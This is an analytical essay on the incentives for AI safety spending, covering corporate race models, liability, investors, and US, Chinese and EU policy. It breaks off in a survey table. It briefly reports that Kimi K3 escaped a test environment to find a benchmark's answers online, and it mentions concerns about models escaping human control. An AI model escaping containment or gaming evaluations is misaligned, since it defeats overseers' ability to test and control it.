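Waiting another month lowers a company's expected payoff by about 0.25% because its profits arrive later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall. The company counts only a third of any reduction in risk, so the extra month has to lower the sum of all the monthly risks by about 8.3 percentage points, three times the total loss of 2.75%. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 points, because delaying together leaves everyone's odds of winning unchanged.

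| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule comes close to halting research. Capability still advances only because each company's compute doubles every six months in the model. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint profit and leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, as well as what people would miss while they waited for better AI.

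Removing the contest alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company already counted all the risk it added, the probability would start at 33%, and removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The contest has a larger effect when companies ignore some of the risk, because a company that ignores two thirds of it gives three times the weight to every reason to hurry, including the contest. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The average is only 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

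Nobody has measured how strongly the AI market rewards arriving early, so Gan set the contest's strength so that companies in the model put 50% of their compute into research, as the scenario assumes. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but it can't confirm that the prize drives real companies.

When the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest in the model produces a 50% share. Each month of development is then so dangerous that a company does better by either almost stopping or rushing through. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, so the problem also arises in plausible cases.

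The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the companies would then put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk are 5% to 10%, but these are general estimates, and Gan argues that the risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff. It fails too if a year's pause for safety research would leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49%, instead of the 40% Gan assumes.

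Companies might still not be careful in those cases. When Gan shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months but keeps the contest at its original strength, the companies race harder and put 95% of their compute into research.

Gan is also less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can achieve alone. In their model, competitors respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, if one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize is small compared with what the companies are worth without it, rivals may even respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

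According to Gan, companies would also slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published every capability finding immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them closer to danger, so none would have a private reason to hurry. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

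### Safety work that helps companies go faster

All these models treat safety as something that slows a company down or uses resources it could spend on speed. But some safety work also improves the product, as human feedback did for chatbots. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead companies to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident. In the two-company game, if careful work improved the product enough for a careful company to beat a fast one half the time, neither company would gain by being fast, even if L were zero.

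That objection is strong for failures that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting files. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, because customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one that has not caused a catastrophe yet. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that they neglect these risks.

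Safety work can also speed up a race by making it less dangerous. In Gan's model, when every company's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra compute from customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, it would be about 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to safety audits but sets no limit on speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

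The same happens if safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% with the companies' pace unchanged. Because the companies speed up, it falls only to 66%. Safety spending still helps in this model, but competition offsets part of the benefit.

### Pressure from investors

A company's managers may want to wait when the people who finance it do not. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that expanding AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years. The leading AI companies have to earn a return on that money while keeping customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

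Selling shares to the public may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision, and angry investors might confront its managers on the next earnings call. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. These are predictions, and neither article documents a case in which such pressure changed a decision.

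Investors who want results this quarter could make a race more likely, even if they don't oppose safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that put less weight on future profits find restraint harder to sustain. Shareholders also have a limited financial stake in avoiding catastrophe, because they can lose only what they invested, even when the company has warned them of the risk. Anthropic's prospectus warned shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

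Some investors have a reason to prefer caution. An investor with equal stakes in both companies in the L = 100 game would want both to be careful, because they gain nothing when one company takes a sale from the other. Large index funds are in a similar position when they own shares in several competing AI companies, though they have no say in a rival whose shares they cannot buy.

Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its training delay, which is also evidence against the idea that investors simply demand speed. Nolan reports that Anthropic said the delay could last beyond January and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security. Investors' support would be tested more if a rival released a clearly better model before the delay ended.

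## When safety spending pays for the company that does it

Even a company in a race will pay for some safety work, because accidents cost it money. Customers leave, courts award damages, regulators impose fines and staff resign. A company that cares only about profit will add safety work until further work would cost more than it saves.

Suppose a company's expected losses from accidents are 100 divided by the number of units of safety work it does, and each unit costs 1. Going from nine units to ten cuts the losses from 11.1 to 10, so the tenth unit pays for itself. The eleventh would save only 0.9, so the company stops at ten. If accidents also did three times as much harm to other people as to the company, and the company had to pay for that too, it would stop at 20.

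This calculation mostly excludes diffuse harms, because their victims can rarely make the company pay. It also excludes most of the damage from a catastrophe, because the owners cannot lose more than the whole company. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion, so they would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk.

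Delaney and colleagues considered three ways safety research can benefit an AI company: a better reputation with customers and recruits, easier compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. In 2024 they expected these benefits to remain weak for three kinds of research: building small deceptive models to study them, examining how AI systems interact, and seeking designs that are safe from the start. They thought progress in these areas might be slow unless governments, charities or universities funded the work.

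### A provider and its clients

Many businesses rent an AI model from a provider instead of building one, so the provider and the business can each do part of the safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement. One example is a group of competing travel agencies that use the same chatbot, which may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

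The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each client over the fee for using the model. Next, each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the clients compete for customers. A client's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b ÷ n^β

Here n is the total amount of safety training data behind the client's version of the model. The cost that would remain even with perfect training is a, which includes ordinary production costs. The avoidable cost of accidents is b when n is 1, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as the data grows. Doubling the data halves the avoidable cost if β is 1 and cuts it by 29% if β is 0.5.

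A client's own data counts in full towards n because it fits the client's business. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant, but it helps every client at once. If the company in the first example is a client, it wants ten units in total. If the provider's work counts as two units, the company adds eight, and if it counts as four, the company adds six.

Clients tend to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win sales from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing from sales that move from one client to another. Suppose eight clients sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, each client gains 3.3 times as much from lowering its costs as the whole industry does. The industry's profit would be highest if each client did about 5.5 units of safety work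 instead of ten.

The other 4.5 units still have value because consumers benefit from the lower costs. When their gain counts too, the best level is about 9.9 units. Even this figure leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers directly.

Competition has a different effect here than in a race for a prize, because safety lowers a client's costs instead of slowing the client down. But more competitors do not always bring more safety, because each new client reduces the others' sales, and a client with fewer sales gains less from preventing accidents.

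The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. Suppose it can save each of the eight clients 1 unit of safety spending by spending 3, or save each of them 3 units by spending 15. The larger effort produces a combined net gain of 9, compared with 5 for the smaller one. But if the provider can capture only half of the clients' savings through higher fees, it earns 4 from the smaller effort and 12 from the larger one. It would therefore make a profit of 1 on the smaller effort and a loss of 3 on the larger, so it chooses the smaller. The clients would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately, and only after the provider has spent the money.

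In this example, the provider's low spending makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the products less safe, because each client still adds enough to reach ten units. Low spending can make the products less safe when there are so many clients that the provider does all the safety work and the clients add nothing.

Tsoy's model covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data, but it excludes catastrophic risk. Its finding that clients spend generously therefore gives no reason to expect them to pay for protection against dangers such as an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A client such as a travel agency would lose few bookings over that danger and could hardly test for it.

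### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a legal minimum could do harm even if companies already exceed it. In the paper's model, a "generalist" builds an AI model and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. The two agree on how to split the revenue before either starts work. Safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

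In the simplest example, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. With an even split, each earns a profit of 0.1875. Suppose a law then requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The generalist can stop its safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before the law. With this split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety.

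A stricter rule that requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1 doubles safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this by promising each other to reach those levels. Once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the generalist worse off than at the start. The rule holds both companies to the higher levels, so both have a selfish reason to support it.

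In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a safety minimum for clients never lowers safety, and it raises safety if it is set above the clients' current level. A very strict minimum, however, may drive clients to stop using AI.

The two models give different results mainly because their clients respond differently when the provider cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's model, clients make up the shortfall even without a law, so a legal minimum below their target changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the client is a specialist that, without a law, adds the same 0.25 to whatever it receives. A generalist that did no safety work would then share the revenue from a product with safety of only 0.25. The weak minimum removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up most of the difference. The timing of the bargaining also matters. The specialist has already agreed its share, so it cannot demand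 more when the generalist does less, whereas Tsoy's clients bargain after seeing the provider's work and can pay less for a less safe model.

Tsoy's assumption is more plausible for problems that clients can fix themselves, such as a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. Laufer and colleagues' assumption is more plausible when the client's costs rise steeply with the amount of safety work the provider leaves undone, for instance when a hospital supplier has to stop another company's model from producing made-up drug doses.

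### Liability, insurance, customers and staff

Making the provider legally responsible for accidents may not increase safety spending. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges clients for the risk it takes on. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If most would happen regardless of training, the extra cost mainly shrinks the business, and the companies may spend less on safety.

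Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a premium that managers see every year. This gives them a reason to spend on safety only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones and charges the careful ones less. Otherwise, being careful doesn't lower a company's premium, and the company may take less care because the insurer will pay for an accident. Policies also have limits. Insurance gives a company no extra reason to prevent losses above the limit, and most of the losses in a catastrophe would be above it.

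Business customers could demand proof of safety before they buy. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. Large buyers may have asked for evidence in private, but customers in general can't have insisted on a public report. Developers' practices have begun to change. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and pressure from Beijing, and does not mention customers.

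Employees can pressure a company more directly, because skilled researchers are hard to replace and can take what they know to a rival. Thorbecke writes that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains how such worries could raise safety spending. If valuable employees threaten to quit, the company may accept safety measures up to some total cost. The employees can then choose the measures that reduce risk most for that cost and check that the company carries them out.

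The essay also warns that pressure may lead companies to spend on the wrong things. A company that mainly wants to quiet its critics will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which may do little for safety if the critics have not thought hard about the risks. Outside assessors and regulators can create the same problem if they focus on what is easy to verify. The essay argues from incentives and offers no data on how often this happens. Still, its argument means that a rise in safety spending after a staff protest does not by itself show that the risk has fallen.

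### Moonshot's less capable hacker

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up some of a model's ability for safety. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, while trying to keep its general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts, so it failed twice as often. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

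Giving up this ability probably lost Moonshot AI few sales. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). The customers most likely to miss the ability are security teams that want to find flaws in their own software.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and its scores fit that aim. The version without the cuts would have led the open models Moonshot compared, but the released version scored below DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash, which got 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The cuts may therefore have prevented little harm, because criminals could already download a model that did better on this test.

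Moonshot also had reasons to want a better reputation. Government evaluators had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during tests, TechInformed reported. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Domestic pressure may also have mattered. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. A week is too short to change a model's training, so the proposal can't have caused the cut, though Moonshot may have expected something like it. Several other Chinese companies took safety steps around the same time, which suggests a common pressure.

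Ordinary commercial incentives explain the cut less well. The victims of a hack would rarely be Moonshot's customers, and once the weights are public, Moonshot cannot block a user who misuses them. A company interested only in sales could have offered the stronger version through its own service, where it can block users, and released the weights of only the weaker one. Moonshot offers the weaker model in both places, although running two versions would also have had drawbacks. Genuine concern and a wish to please regulators both remain plausible motives. The evidence for concern would be stronger if the cut had lost Moonshot its place among the leading coding models.

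## What governments want from AI and from safety rules

Pressure from Beijing may have been one reason Moonshot made its model worse at hacking. Governments have to protect the public and, unlike customers and staff, can order companies to spend on safety. But they also have reasons to hold back, because they want economic growth, compete with other states for military and economic power, and pay for the oversight of companies.

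### One rule, four roles

Suppose a country is considering a law that requires six weeks of testing before any new AI model goes on sale. The table gives invented values for what the law is worth to the country in each role its government plays.

| Role | Rival state has no such law | Rival state has the same law |
|---|---|---|
| Protector of the public | +60 | +60 |
| Promoter of growth | −25 | −25 |
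| Military and economic rival | −45 | 0 |
| Payer for oversight | −5 | −5 |
| Total | −15 | +30 |

The law protects residents equally well whether or not the rival state passes it too, but it is worth passing only if the rival does. A ministry responsible only for public safety would support it in either case, while a defence ministry might oppose it unless the rival had agreed to it.

Governments value other rules for different reasons. A duty to guard model weights against thieves protects the public and keeps the model away from foreign rivals, so a defence ministry has its own reason to want it. If companies must hire private auditors, taxpayers pay less for oversight, though the government still needs experts who can recognise a bad audit. If people avoid AI they do not trust, safety rules can also help growth by increasing trust.

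### RAND's game between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine the effect of rivalry in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They imagine two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between "baseline" development and an "accelerated" path that takes resources away from reducing risk.

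One of the two is certain to build AGI first. That country receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

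The left side is the gain a country expects from accelerating alone, before the cost. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, that gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table uses these invented numbers to show one country's expected payoff at two levels of c.

| | Rival baseline | Rival accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Accelerated, c = 10 | 74 | 50 |
| Baseline, c = 40 | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerated, c = 40 | 44 | 20 |

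When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. When c is 40, each does best by matching the other. RAND calls this a coordination game, which works like the assurance game between companies. In this case, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will.

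However large c becomes, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the careful country is assumed to bear the full cost even if it finishes first. If a careful winner could avoid that cost, restraint would be the better choice in this example once c passed 120, whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

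In a second version, the countries keep developing AI in rounds until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each sticks to one path throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, a country has to earn about 1.6 more per round when both hold back than it would by accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to earn 14 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

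A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side accelerates even once. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as mutual restraint leaves both better off in each round than mutual acceleration. But it works only if each country can detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues stress the need for verification.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or AI systems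 that pursue the wrong goals.

### Whether governments steer their companies

Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player. They assume governments guide companies' choices and can always speed up development by moving resources away from safety.

That assumption fits the United States poorly. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slower pace in September 2026 and President Donald Trump rejected it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. OpenAI's dropped release and Anthropic's training delay showed that companies could hold back without a government order.

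However, the White House can block a model when it wants to. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI. Blocking two products is much easier than setting the pace of research inside a company.

Companies influence governments too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a US–China race comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had privileged information and something to gain. If they are right, a government's estimates of A and c may partly reflect what its companies want it to believe.

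### The case that racing harms the country that races

*Against racing to AGI* argues that even a state that cares only about its own interests should not race. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

The paper first lowers the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and a test that reveals a danger helps little if nobody is willing to stop. Even an AI system that does what its owner wants could be used to seize power, or could help find an enemy's nuclear submarines. Preventing such outcomes takes laws and treaties, which are harder to speed up than AI development.

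Next, it lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Dominance might require a long lead, and a rival that falls behind can steal model weights or sabotage data centres.

A country now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so a country that cannot influence its rival has no reason to hold back. The argument therefore depends on restraint by one side making restraint by the other more likely. Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of holding back if the country does too, but only a 20% chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.1 on average, and racing 1.4. The paper's scores are meant only as a ranking, so this calculation is just an illustration.

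It is uncertain whether China would respond this way. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. If China is not racing yet, an American race could persuade it to start.

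Racing could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over AI research that looks harmless. They think the risk would be greater if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

*Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence as an alternative, with each state threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. This might give states more time, but it could also lead to military escalation, and better algorithms would eventually make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. The paper favours agreements with verification and penalties, though it acknowledges that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to work.

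### The United States and its states

Trump believes "Whoever wins AI, wins". He has called fears about AI a "hoax", and in September he said that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he ruled out working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

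In RAND's terms, Trump seems to believe that A is far larger than B and that c is small, which would make accelerating the sensible choice. He may not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game called deadlock, in which a country that expects to win and sees little danger would rather race than have both sides pause. Such a government would change its mind only if it became more worried about the danger or less confident of winning, so verification would not persuade it.

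Trump's policies are less consistent than his remarks. An executive order in June let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, but the ban on two of Anthropic's models came the same month. In late September, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Three days later, he signed the White House Accord, which includes commitments to safety audits.

State governments also have to protect the public, but they are not responsible for competing with China. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that they have increasingly regulated AI despite Trump's warning not to. Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal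 rules would override parts of state laws like Colorado's.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, and in May the governor signed a new law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced the legislature, but states also want investment and jobs, so federal pressure may not be the whole explanation.

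Congress could settle the conflict by passing a law. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own AI purchases.

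In November one of the sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. This would prevent a weak national law from replacing a strong state one, but companies might still face different rules in different states. Her party takes control of the House of Representatives in January.

### China and the European Union

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The cost of those standards to Chinese companies is not yet clear.

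In October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Controls can also keep valuable technology from competitors, so the proposal is little evidence of whether China would give up an advantage for safety. It also weakens the argument that China's few technology controls show it isn't racing, although the draft exempts technology that is already public.

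The strongest sign of concern came from a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control, and that a rapid cycle of AI improving itself could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

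If China's leaders share this view, they may see the contest as a coordination game and be willing to hold back if the United States does. But a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to call for caution, because a slowdown gives it time to catch up. An essay does not commit China to anything, so it is weaker evidence that China would hold back than an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be.

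The European Union (EU) has had a broad AI law since 2024, but it has delayed some key rules for "high-risk" uses. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, summarises *New York Times* reporting on the law's problems. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The law largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe, which made it unclear whether the law covered a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's systems. The Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and a scientific panel on the most advanced models had no members until June 2026.

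In September the commissioners were debating whether to toughen the rules, and whether doing so would harm Europe's economy and global position if nobody else followed. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had warned a year earlier that Europe could have the best regulations and nothing to regulate if all the leading AI companies were American or Chinese. But because Europe has few leading companies, foreign developers would pay most of the cost of complying with strict rules. Those developers might then release their products late in Europe, or not at all.

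### Countries that import AI and the UN's proposal

Most countries have no leading AI company to protect, so a safety rule does little to weaken their position in the race for power. They still want the benefits of AI quickly. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety can help poorer countries adopt AI, because people use technology they trust and investors like stable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, which spread widely with the help of strong security and the backing of established institutions.

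Weak security can be expensive. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They also say that cybercrime cost African countries $4.12 billion in 2021, or 10% of GDP. That percentage must be wrong, because Africa's combined GDP was more than $2 trillion, so the share was about 0.2%.

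The argument is convincing for dangers that users notice, such as fraud, but M-PESA's success isn't evidence that protection against rare catastrophes helps adoption. Importing countries also have little power to change how a foreign company trains its models. They can refuse to buy a product, but the company may not think a small market is worth a redesign.

A global agreement could give them more influence. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent inspectors could give two mistrustful countries the reliable information they need in a coordination game. But the United States would have to let the inspectors in, and Parekh reports that Trump told the UN General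 Assembly in September that his country would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

### Whether every major power chose innovation over safety

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded in its report on AI governance in 2025 that "every major power chose innovation over safety". In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) attributes this to insecurity. A state that fears its rivals invests in AI, which makes the rivals more afraid, so they invest too. The same fear makes states unwilling to accept binding international rules, and weak rules do not ease it. Public anger at the harm AI does can lead to regulation, but the anger usually builds slowly, and lobbying can weaken the rules that follow.

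The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit, but China signed it. Reddy, who cites the AI summits as evidence, wrongly writes that the two most capable states walked away from the one in Paris.

The verdict fits the Trump administration's policies in 2025, when it revoked the previous president's order on AI oversight, published a plan for faster innovation and began its campaign against state AI laws. It is too sweeping for 2026, when the White House temporarily banned two leading models, American states kept passing AI laws, and China said it would speed up its own AI legislation. The EU postponed parts of its law but did not repeal it.

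None of the three powers has limited how fast its own companies may develop AI. Most of their safety measures, such as audits and export controls, put them at little disadvantage in competing with other states. The ban on Anthropic's models was an exception, but it lasted only a couple of weeks.

A government that would accept a common limit may still refuse to act alone, so this pattern alone does not show that governments care more about speed than safety. That could explain the European Commission's hesitation, since the commissioners worried that nobody else would follow. But Trump rejected cooperation with China on the grounds that the United States was ahead, so it does not explain his position.

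## What civil society and the public want

Citizens and campaign groups are not trying to launch products or beat foreign rivals, which are two of the main reasons for holding back on safety. They also bear much of the harm from AI and pay little of the direct cost of preventing it, so one would expect them to want more safety spending than companies do.

But some of the cost reaches the public indirectly. Suppose computing makes up half the price of a $20 monthly subscription, and safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost, as it does at OpenAI. If the company passes on the whole increase, the price rises by $2 a month, or $24 a year. A subscriber gains $6 a year overall if the monitoring prevents $30 in expected harm to them, but loses $19 if it prevents only $5. People who never use the service get the protection without paying for it.

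Delay also harms some people more than others, so a patients' charity may want faster development than a privacy group does. Workers can have interests on both sides. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) note that trade unions tend to describe AI as both an economic opportunity for the companies their members depend on and a threat to their members' jobs and rights.

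### A survey experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied public opinion with a conjoint experiment. People chose between invented packages whose features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature affected their choices. The survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries.

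Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both.

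A proposal's aim had the largest effect on its chance of winning. Proposals aimed at safety were 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. Government rules had a 2.9-point advantage over rules made by firms, and international rules had the same advantage over national ones.

By these estimates, the most popular package combines safety, government authority and international rules, and would win about 59% of the time. The least popular combines innovation, self-regulation by firms and national rules, and would win about 41% of the time. Even the least popular safety package would win more often (53%) than the most popular innovation package (47%).

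These preferences are clear on average, but many individual choices were probably not firmly held. People picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more than the second, a gap nearly as large as the effect of safety. This order effect does not bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

The table shows each effect in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents leaned the other way, and a dagger (†) marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

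| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
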